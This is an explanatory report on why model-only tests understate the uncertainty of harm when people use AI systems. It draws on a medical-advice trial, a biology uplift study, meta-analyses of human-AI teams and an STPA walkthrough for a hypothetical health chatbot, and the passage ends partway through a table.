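# Capturing Uncertainty from Human-AI Interaction in the Safety Assessment of AI Systems

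## What a safety assessment leaves out when it tests only the software

A safety assessment of an AI system is a structured judgement of what harm the system could cause, how likely that harm is and whether it is acceptable. AI companies assess their own products, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar work. Much of the evidence comes from model-only tests, in which a tester gives the software fixed inputs and scores its outputs, with no user involved. But harm also depends on what people ask, what they tell the system, how far they trust it and what they do with its answers. Model-only tests do not measure these things, so an assessment based only on them leaves the risk of harm uncertain, however well the system scores.

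Suppose a health service wants to put a chatbot on its website to tell visitors whether a symptom needs a doctor. An assessor would list the ways a visitor could come to harm, estimate how often each would happen and judge whether the service could tolerate that. A model-only test might use 500 written cases, each with an answer that doctors have agreed on. If the chatbot matches the doctors on 475, it scores 95%. That score measures how well it answers complete, well-written cases, not the share of visitors who end up doing the right thing. A trial of medical advice has measured how much the two can differ.

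### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the idea of risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

In one triplet for the health chatbot, a visitor having a heart attack might describe it as heartburn, be told to take an antacid and stay at home. This happens in, say, one in 200,000 visits, and the visitor may die. In another, the chatbot sends a healthy person to hospital once in 50 visits, wasting their evening. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced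 AI Risk Management* (2025) applies their triplet to AI, alongside the definition of risk in an international guide for product safety standards, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The heart attack scenario has three steps: the visitor's description, the chatbot's reply and the visitor's decision. A model-only test examines only the reply. Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between hazard and risk applies here. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the chance that the danger turns into actual damage. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much larger in a rowboat than in a liner. They also counted simple awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road runs less risk from it. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer about drug doses is less risky for a user who knows that the chatbot gets doses wrong.

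An accident with a different kind of AI shows how much safety can depend on the human operator. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the public reports on the crash. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Its designers had not made it brake in an emergency once a crash was imminent, because they assumed the operator in the car would intervene. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the drive, and Uber had no system for monitoring operators' attention. Testing the software could have exposed the faulty classification, but not how often an operator would be watching the road, which the design depended on.

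No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a category for everything nobody had thought of and gave it a probability like any other. This category matters for chatbots. For example, some users hold conversations so long that the model's safety training loses some of its effect, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre for free speech research at Columbia University. The essay borrows a standard from the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it.

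### Where a person changes the outcome

A person first decides whether to use the system at all. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (March 2026) reported that 32% of American adults had used chatbots this way in the past year. About one in five of those users gave trouble affording or reaching health care as a major reason, and the proportion was higher among young users and those on low incomes. People who use a chatbot because they can't see a doctor have no doctor to catch its mistakes, so their reason for using it affects the severity of harm as well as its frequency.

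The person who writes a test case knows which facts matter and includes them. A person at home may type "bad headache, what can I take?" without mentioning that they take a blood thinner, because they don't know it matters. The chatbot's reply may then be dangerous for them even if it correctly answers the question they typed.

People also differ in whether they believe what they read. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, about a third of recent users of AI health information trusted its accuracy, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. In a later KFF poll, most users of AI and social media were confident they could tell true information from false, though their confidence is not evidence that they can.

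What people do next is harder to observe. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites two experiments with contrasting results. Luettgau and colleagues found that people later reported following the advice on health, careers and relationships that an AI system gave them in a 20-minute conversation. Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, and few people adopted the badly justified advice. These results suggest that people act on AI advice but not blindly, although the first relies on participants' own reports, which may not match what they did.

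How people use an AI system, and how it affects them, can change with experience. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who answered again, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The study is observational, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, though the researchers tried to correct for this statistically. Still, a test on a single day would have missed both the decline in well-being and the fact that some people stopped using chatbots.

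### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, measured by how far a person expects a system to be right or helpful. Reliance is a behaviour, and means acting on the system's output. Over-reliance is acting on an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring one that is right.

People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguished them with a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance. Other factors can intervene. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a patient may doubt a chatbot but follow its advice because the clinic is closed. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

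One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own check. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had invented. They also note that definitions of over-reliance presuppose a right answer. There is no right answer to a question such as whether to leave a partner, so over-reliance on advice about it is harder to detect and perhaps more consequential.

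Reducing reliance can also cause harm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A warning that made visitors ignore the health chatbot altogether would end over-reliance, but it would also leave people at home with symptoms that the chatbot had correctly identified as urgent.

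### Variability and lack of knowledge

An assessor who asks how often users over-rely on a system is uncertain for two reasons. The first is variability, the real differences between people, tasks or occasions, which more data can describe but not remove. The second is lack of knowledge, which more or better data would reduce. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Uncertainty and Variability* illustrates the distinction with body weight. Weighing everyone on a scale gives a better estimate of the average than guessing by eye, but it doesn't change how much their weights differ. Technical writing, such as the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), often calls the first aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

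A small invented example shows both at work. Suppose 1,000 people use the health chatbot. When it gives a wrong answer, 900 of them act on it 2% of the time and the other 100 act on it 82% of the time. The average rate of over-reliance is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.82}{1000} = 0.10$$

or 10%. Nobody in the group behaves like that. Most are much safer than the average, and a hundred are in serious danger. That is variability, and the average has hidden it.

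Now suppose the assessor does not know these figures and studies 20 people drawn at random from a large population with the same mix. For simplicity, assume the study measures each person's own rate exactly. The chance that the sample includes nobody from the trusting tenth is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If that happened, the assessor would report a rate of 2%. A sample with four of them would give 18%. This spread comes from lack of knowledge, so a larger sample would reduce it, but would not change how trusting the trusting tenth are. With 2,000 people, the estimate would usually fall within about a percentage point of 10%.

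A larger sample does not reduce every kind of uncertainty. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) lists an unrepresentative sample, such as one that includes only the dirtiest plants in an industry, as a source of error. Testing two thousand technically minded volunteers would give a precise estimate for people like them, but that estimate might not hold for other users. The handbook also advises reporting high percentiles, such as the 95th, along with the mean. In the invented example, adding a high percentile would have exposed the problem.

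*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar result for quiz teams that could call on AI helpers. Teams failed to take correct AI help in 3.9% of the cases where it was offered, and wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. A strong team under-relied on the AI and a weak team over-relied on it, although the average suggests mild under-reliance. A designer who urged every team to trust the AI more would therefore have made things worse for the weak team.

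Unlike variability in body weight, variability in reliance depends on the system's design as well as on its users. A developer can change how users behave, for instance by adding a step that makes them stop and check, so an assessor has to measure the variability again when the design changes.

### Three layers of evaluation

The best-known proposal for bringing people into the assessment of generative AI came from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, set out three layers, each of which adds context to the one before:

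- **Capability**: what the system and its technical parts do, including its outputs and training data.
- **Human interaction**: what happens to the people who use the system, and how well person and system perform together.
- **Systemic impact**: effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Finding out whether those statements deceive anyone takes a study of people, because it depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output clearly. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on things like fact-checking institutions, and some effects at that level are too small to detect in any one user. Different teams can work on all three layers at once.

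Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction were rare. They did not assume the collection was complete, and it is now three years old.

The Knight essay accepts the same premise but draws a stronger conclusion. Weidinger and colleagues treat a capability result as an early indicator of harm, to which the other layers add context. The essay argues that assessors who start from a model's hazards tend to end up with fixes to the model, whether or not those fixes reduce harm. It recommends starting from the harm and working back to whatever produced it. This disagreement about where to begin affects how an assessor spends a limited budget.

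### Harms that build up over an exchange

Most model-only tests look at one prompt and one reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang et al., 2025) argues that such tests are bound to miss certain harms, however good the prompts are. Some harms are compositional, meaning that each reply is innocuous but repetition causes damage. A companion chatbot can harmlessly tell a lonely user "I'm always here for you" once, but repeating it every night for a year may do harm. Other harms are emergent, meaning that they appear only after several turns. The paper cites evidence that models express selfhood, emotion or attachment disproportionately later in a conversation, so a test of the opening reply would miss these expressions.

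"Capturing Uncertainty from Human-AI Interaction in the Safety Assessment of AI Systems" also criticizes fixed prompts for assuming a "universal" user, although models adjust to whoever seems to be typing. It cites a study that found more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English. Its other criticism is that these tests examine only the model's outputs. A classifier can flag a reply as manipulative, but it doesn't measure whether the reply changed the person's decision.

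Ibrahim and colleagues call an evaluation interactive if it follows an exchange over many turns or measures the exchange's effect on the user. An automated test with a realistic simulated user can meet this definition, so assessing interaction doesn't require human participants in every test. A study in which people rate single replies is still static.

### What model-only tests do well

These critics would all keep model-only tests. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation critical, and Ibrahim and colleagues call controlled test sets a necessary starting point and concede that studies with people cost more. Once someone has written 500 medical cases, running them again costs little beyond the computing. Researchers can also give two versions of a model identical questions, so a large difference in score probably comes from the models rather than from differences between volunteers.

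Speed may be the most important advantage of a fixed test, which can give a result on each new version of a model before anybody uses it. The two waves of the Character.AI survey were a year apart, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period.

For some harms, the output is most of what an assessor needs to see. Toxic or illegal content, for example, is recognisable regardless of who asked for it. Model-only tests can also support a claim that a model is unable to do something. If skilled testers try hard and cannot get working instructions for a weapon from the model, an ordinary user is unlikely to succeed. This reasoning depends on how hard the testers tried, and it does not apply to the health chatbot, where the danger comes from an ordinary question and a plausible reply.

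Testers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once an experiment with people has established that a pattern in a model's replies leads to a particular effect, testers can search for that pattern automatically in later models. This quicker test can replace a new experiment as long as users keep responding to the pattern in the same way.

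## How results with people differ from results of the model alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) provides the clearest measurement of this difference. The randomised trial of medical advice included 1,298 adults in the UK and compared how well three AI models did alone with how well people did when using them. The models did well alone, but people who used them did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way, and did worse on one measure.

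### The trial of medical advice

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five courses of action was right, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered, as a real patient would.

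Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

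They also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions directly, 60 times per scenario. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant was asking.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
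| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which implies that the control group named one in up to about 48% of cases. The AI users and the control group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, and all the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

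The drop from the models' scores to the users' scores shows how misleading a model-only test would have been, while the difference between the users and the control group shows whether the chatbots helped. These are separate questions because a chatbot's users could score well below the model and still do much better than people without it, though that did not happen here.

### Where the correct answers went missing

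Some of the loss happened while participants were describing the problem. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with participants. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not.

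One detail in a participant's message could reverse GPT-4o's advice. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly sent that person to emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat the pair as a sign that the model is inconsistent, since the two messages were very similar. However, sudden onset is also a warning sign that a doctor would ask about.

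The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The larger loss came after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models, but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers. So in roughly half or more of the conversations that contained a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions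 from wrong ones. They relied too little on the correct suggestions and too much on the wrong ones. In the 30 conversations, two participants explained their choice as if the chatbot were a person, and one of them said it had seemed confident.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the drop. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. Participants named little more than one condition each. If the models alone tended to name several, part of the fall from 95% to under 34.5% reflects the length of the lists. The question about the course of action does not have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. The gap on that question was about 12 percentage points on average, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

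### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results with people. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26 of the 30. The exam scores and users' scores were also largely uncorrelated, so an assessor could not reliably predict users' results by adjusting the exam score downward. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

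The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o, which was told to use everyday language and claim no medical knowledge. The simulated patients consulted the same three models in 300 conversations. They did better than people, getting the course of action right 57.3% of the time and the conditions right 60.7% of the time. They also varied little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

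To see whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a regression line for each model. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, while a coefficient of 0 would mean that the simulated scores did not help predict people's scores.

| Model consulted | Course of action | Relevant conditions |
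|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Only GPT-4o's coefficient for the course of action is clearly above zero. Each line is fitted to ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide, but none of them reaches 1. The researchers added this comparison after registering their plan for the trial, and they used one prompt and one model for all the simulated patients. The result is evidence against that simulation, but other designs for simulated users need to be compared with people separately.

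### How much of the result still holds

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, and say it is unclear whether better models would narrow or widen the gap between results with users and results from the model alone. When given all the facts, the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add at most about five percentage points on that measure. This suggests that to do much better with users, newer models would have to get more information from them and present conclusions more clearly.

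The models had more room to improve in choosing a course of action. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports a test of 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, without users. The best model chose correctly 78% of the time, and the newer models were no better overall than the older ones. The 16 included o4-mini, from 2025, but the finding does not extend to models from late 2026.

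Participants were acting out a scenario, so they felt no pain or fear, and they had a written description of symptoms that a real patient would have to notice and put into words. They earned £2.25 whatever they answered, so some may not have tried very hard. Low effort could widen the gap between the models' results alone and those of people using them. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between AI users and the control group, because both groups had the same pay and scenarios, and the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

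The trial showed only that these chatbots were no better than the control group's good alternatives, a search engine and a trusted public health website. It does not show that a chatbot is worse than nothing. In a country without such a website, the same chatbots might have done better than the control. Anyone repeating the trial would also have to decide what counts as a control now, because AI summaries in search results were still in limited use in 2024 and have since become more common.

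No direct repeat with models from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public yet. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, comes close. It compared AI help with ordinary web search among 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be available. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, responds directly to the earlier finding. It compares a structured chatbot interface with a standard one, for people who leave out symptoms or misread the advice.

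*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested one remedy for missing information, which is to have the chatbot draw it out. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were reporting their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the model chose. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a clinician. Those four versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions and the model's own.

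This is good evidence, from people with real symptoms, that a developer can recover some of the information users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it or did next. In the British trial, more of the correct answers were lost at that later stage.

How users describe their symptoms still affects the advice that newer products give. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes a test in which the chatbot was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users played down their symptoms, or mentioned friends or family who did. People who play down symptoms in a chat may also be slow to see a doctor, in which case the chatbot's error would encourage them to delay further.

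### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

In biosecurity, assessors worry that a chatbot might give untrained people the abilities of specialists. They test this with a human uplift study, an experiment that compares what people can do with and without access to an AI system. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran one on eight benchmarks, all made up of computer-based tasks. A separate laboratory trial has tested novices on physical work.

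The study had two groups of novices. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those working without AI could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries, while the others could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

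AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy with AI was about 3.5 times as high as without it. People with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, they scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for people without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. For that task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching that AI could have helped with. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

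People with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible, but models alone often scored higher than people with AI. On one benchmark, people with AI scored 25.3% and models alone 49.2%. On another, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%, and on a third they were almost level. A comparison with the best single model is demanding, because a novice with several models to choose from does not know in advance which will do best.

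The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. People with AI scored 27.8%, while the models alone averaged 10.7% and the best reached 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of an exception than they appear.

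Most people with AI (83.1%) tried to verify the models' output, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On these tasks, relying too little on the models may therefore have hurt scores more than relying too much. Both groups were overconfident, but people with AI were less so. When they said they were 100% sure, their average score was about 45%, compared with 35% for people without AI.

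The small number of participants limits how well the study can measure variability. Ten people answered most of the written questions, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. Having each person answer many questions makes the average for this group more precise but reveals little about how much other novices would differ from it.

### Pooled evidence on people working with AI

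The two studies differ on whether AI access helps, but in both, people with AI often did worse than the AI alone. A much larger set of experiments shows the same shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, as of 26 October 2026. They report each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

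People with AI did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with *g* = −0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

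The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, in 106 mostly older experiments with mostly non-generative AI. Almost none of the studies overlap, so the new analysis is close to an independent check. The earlier figures were 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better of people or AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* recounts that the results behind this average depended on relative ability. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it.

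According to the summary in *Confirmation bias (2025)*, the 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. It found no overall loss or gain in experiments from 2022 and 2023. The loss is therefore a tendency that a particular task or design can reverse.

In the new analysis, people gained most from AI when the AI was stronger than they were. They also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Paid online workers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

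Feedback may also affect how well people perform with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* re-analyzes the 74 studies behind the earlier result. Combined performance was somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with a gain over both the person and the AI alone when participants also got this feedback, and with a loss when they did not. People asking a chatbot about a symptom at home seldom get quick, clear feedback, which may be one reason they find its suggestions hard to judge.

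These averages are a poor guide to any particular product, because more than 90% of the variation in the new analysis reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The evidence on doctors and other clinicians is more limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, only two of which could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with AI were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a large drop in accuracy and a large gain.

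### The likely size and direction of the gap

When a model is better at a task than the people using it, its score alone will usually overstate what they achieve with it. This becomes more common as models improve, so people could keep falling short of the model's score even while their own results improve. Where people know more than the model, or where the work is open-ended, they may do better with the model than it does alone, and a model-only test would then understate what they can do. Such an understatement matters most for misuse, because an assessor could conclude from a poor model score that people can't use the model to carry out a dangerous task.

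Whether AI access helps depends on what people would otherwise use. Members of the public could use good websites about common illnesses, and up to about 48% of the control group's answers included a relevant condition. On the biology benchmarks, accuracy with web search alone was about 5%, so there was much more room for AI to help. The two studies also differ in their models, participants and time allowed, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the difference.

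Accuracy also drops when people describe the problem to the model. The best evidence is the Fitbit study, which varied the style of questioning at random and found that accuracy changed with it.

Knowing the subject probably helps people describe a problem and judge the model's reply. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists, despite their training, read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

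These results don't give an assessor a standard reduction to apply to a model's score. The invented health chatbot from the previous section scored 95% on its written cases. If accuracy dropped by the same proportion with its users as it did with the British participants in choosing a course of action, its users would be right about 75% of the time. If it dropped as much as it did in naming conditions, the figure would be about 34%. The chatbot's task is closer to choosing a course of action, which favours the higher figure, but neither is a forecast for a different model and different users. The sampling error in the chatbot's 500-case test is about two percentage points either way. More written cases would shrink that error, but only a study of the chatbot's own users could narrow the 40-point range between the two figures.

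## Deciding which users, uses and interaction failures to assess

An assessor cannot study every kind of user doing everything a product allows, so they first decide what counts as part of the system, list who will use it and for what, and work out how interactions between users and the system could cause harm. Safety engineers have methods for finding such failures in aircraft and power stations. Researchers have recently begun to apply one of these methods, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to advanced AI, for example in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

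### Drawing the boundary

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises analysts to put inside the system boundary whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear power station, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it. In the hypothetical chatbot example, the health service controls the model's instructions, the web page, the wording of replies and the phone line that the chatbot refers people to. It does not control who falls ill or how far they live from a hospital.

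Visitors are a harder case because nobody designs them. But the page affects what they type and believe, so the service has partial control over what they do and should put them inside the boundary. If it leaves them out, it will treat a misreading of good advice as the visitor's mistake, and nobody will check the wording.

Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The cause was the interaction between the pilots and the simulator. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't show this, so pilots went on braking longer and harder than they needed to. An engineer who looked only at the pedals would have made them stronger, and one who looked only at the pilots would have retrained them.

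The assessment should also cover the organisation that deploys the system, as Uber's failure to monitor its operators showed. The health service's assessor would ask who reads complaints about the chatbot, who updates its advice, and whether anyone answers the phone line overnight.

### Listing users and uses

Grouping users by what could change the outcome is more useful than grouping them by age or sex alone. A parent asking about a baby cannot say how the baby's pain feels. Someone with limited English may describe a symptom well but misunderstand the reply. A person on blood thinners is at greater risk from a bad answer about a headache. People who can't see a doctor have nobody to catch a mistake. One person may belong to several of these groups.

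For uses, a scheme adopted by Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, gives four headings: use, misuse, abuse and disuse. They ask whether a person intends to use the output as the designer meant. For the chatbot, the headings might produce these entries:

- **Use**: an adult asks whether a new symptom needs a doctor.
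- **Misuse**: someone types questions about a person who has collapsed instead of calling an ambulance.
- **Abuse**: someone invents symptoms to get a quicker appointment.
- **Disuse**: a visitor who got a silly answer last month ignores a good one today.

Records of calls to the existing phone line would suggest more entries, including foreseeable misuse, which some laws require developers to consider.

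### STPA, step by step

STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not activate, so the aircraft's protective logic kept the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, from deploying. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop faster, which instead drove the plane forward into a highway embankment.

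**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks what the people with a stake in the system could not accept losing. For the chatbot, a visitor could die or suffer lasting injury (L1), or emergency staff could lose time that sicker patients needed (L2). A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The chatbot has two obvious ones:

- **H1**: a visitor who needs urgent care is not getting it (L1).
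- **H2**: a visitor who does not need urgent care is using it (L2).

"The chatbot gives a wrong answer" is a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes at this stage because doing so makes other causes easier to overlook. A visitor can also end up in H1 after a correct answer. The Knight essay's advice to start from the harm and work backwards leads to the same order. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing at most seven to ten hazards and inverting each one to get a requirement.

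Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller acts on beliefs about what it controls, and a person's beliefs form a mental model. The visitor controls their own care, using what they feel and what the chatbot replies. The chatbot chooses its questions and advice using only what the visitor types. Managers set the chatbot's instructions and learn about the results from complaints.

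Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a gap. Here, neither the chatbot nor its managers receive information about what a visitor did after closing the page. Visitors' complaints would not reveal cases where the visitor stayed at home and died.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each action in the diagram and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. For the visitor's action of seeking urgent care, they are:

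- **Not taking the action**: a visitor with a sudden, severe headache stays at home (H1).
- **Taking it in the wrong circumstances**: a visitor with a cold goes to the emergency department (H2).
- **Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order**: a visitor with a heart attack tries antacids for three hours before calling an ambulance (H1).
- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long**: a visitor with a heart attack leaves the waiting room before a doctor has seen them (H1).

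Each entry gives the visitor's true condition, not what they believe it is. "A visitor who thinks it is a migraine stays at home" already explains why the visitor stays there, and explanations belong to the next step.

Finally, the analyst identifies loss scenarios by working backwards from each unsafe action to its causes. A controller's beliefs can be wrong because the information it received was wrong, it misread or ignored correct information, the information came late or never, or the system has no way to provide it. Applying these causes to a visitor who wrongly stays at home, and to the chatbot advising them, gives five interaction failures.

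| Interaction failure | Example | What a study would need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted symptom | The visitor doesn't mention that a headache came on suddenly, and the chatbot doesn't ask | What the visitor knew, and what they typed |
| Wrong answer believed | The chatbot recommends rest, and the visitor rests | The advice, the right answer and what the visitor did |
| Right answer ignored | The chatbot recommends an ambulance, and the visitor thinks it overcautious | What the visitor did, and why |
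| Advice read as reassurance | The chatbot calls the pain "probably muscular" but lists signs that need an ambulance. The visitor has one of them but remembers only "probably muscular" | What the visitor thinks the advice was |
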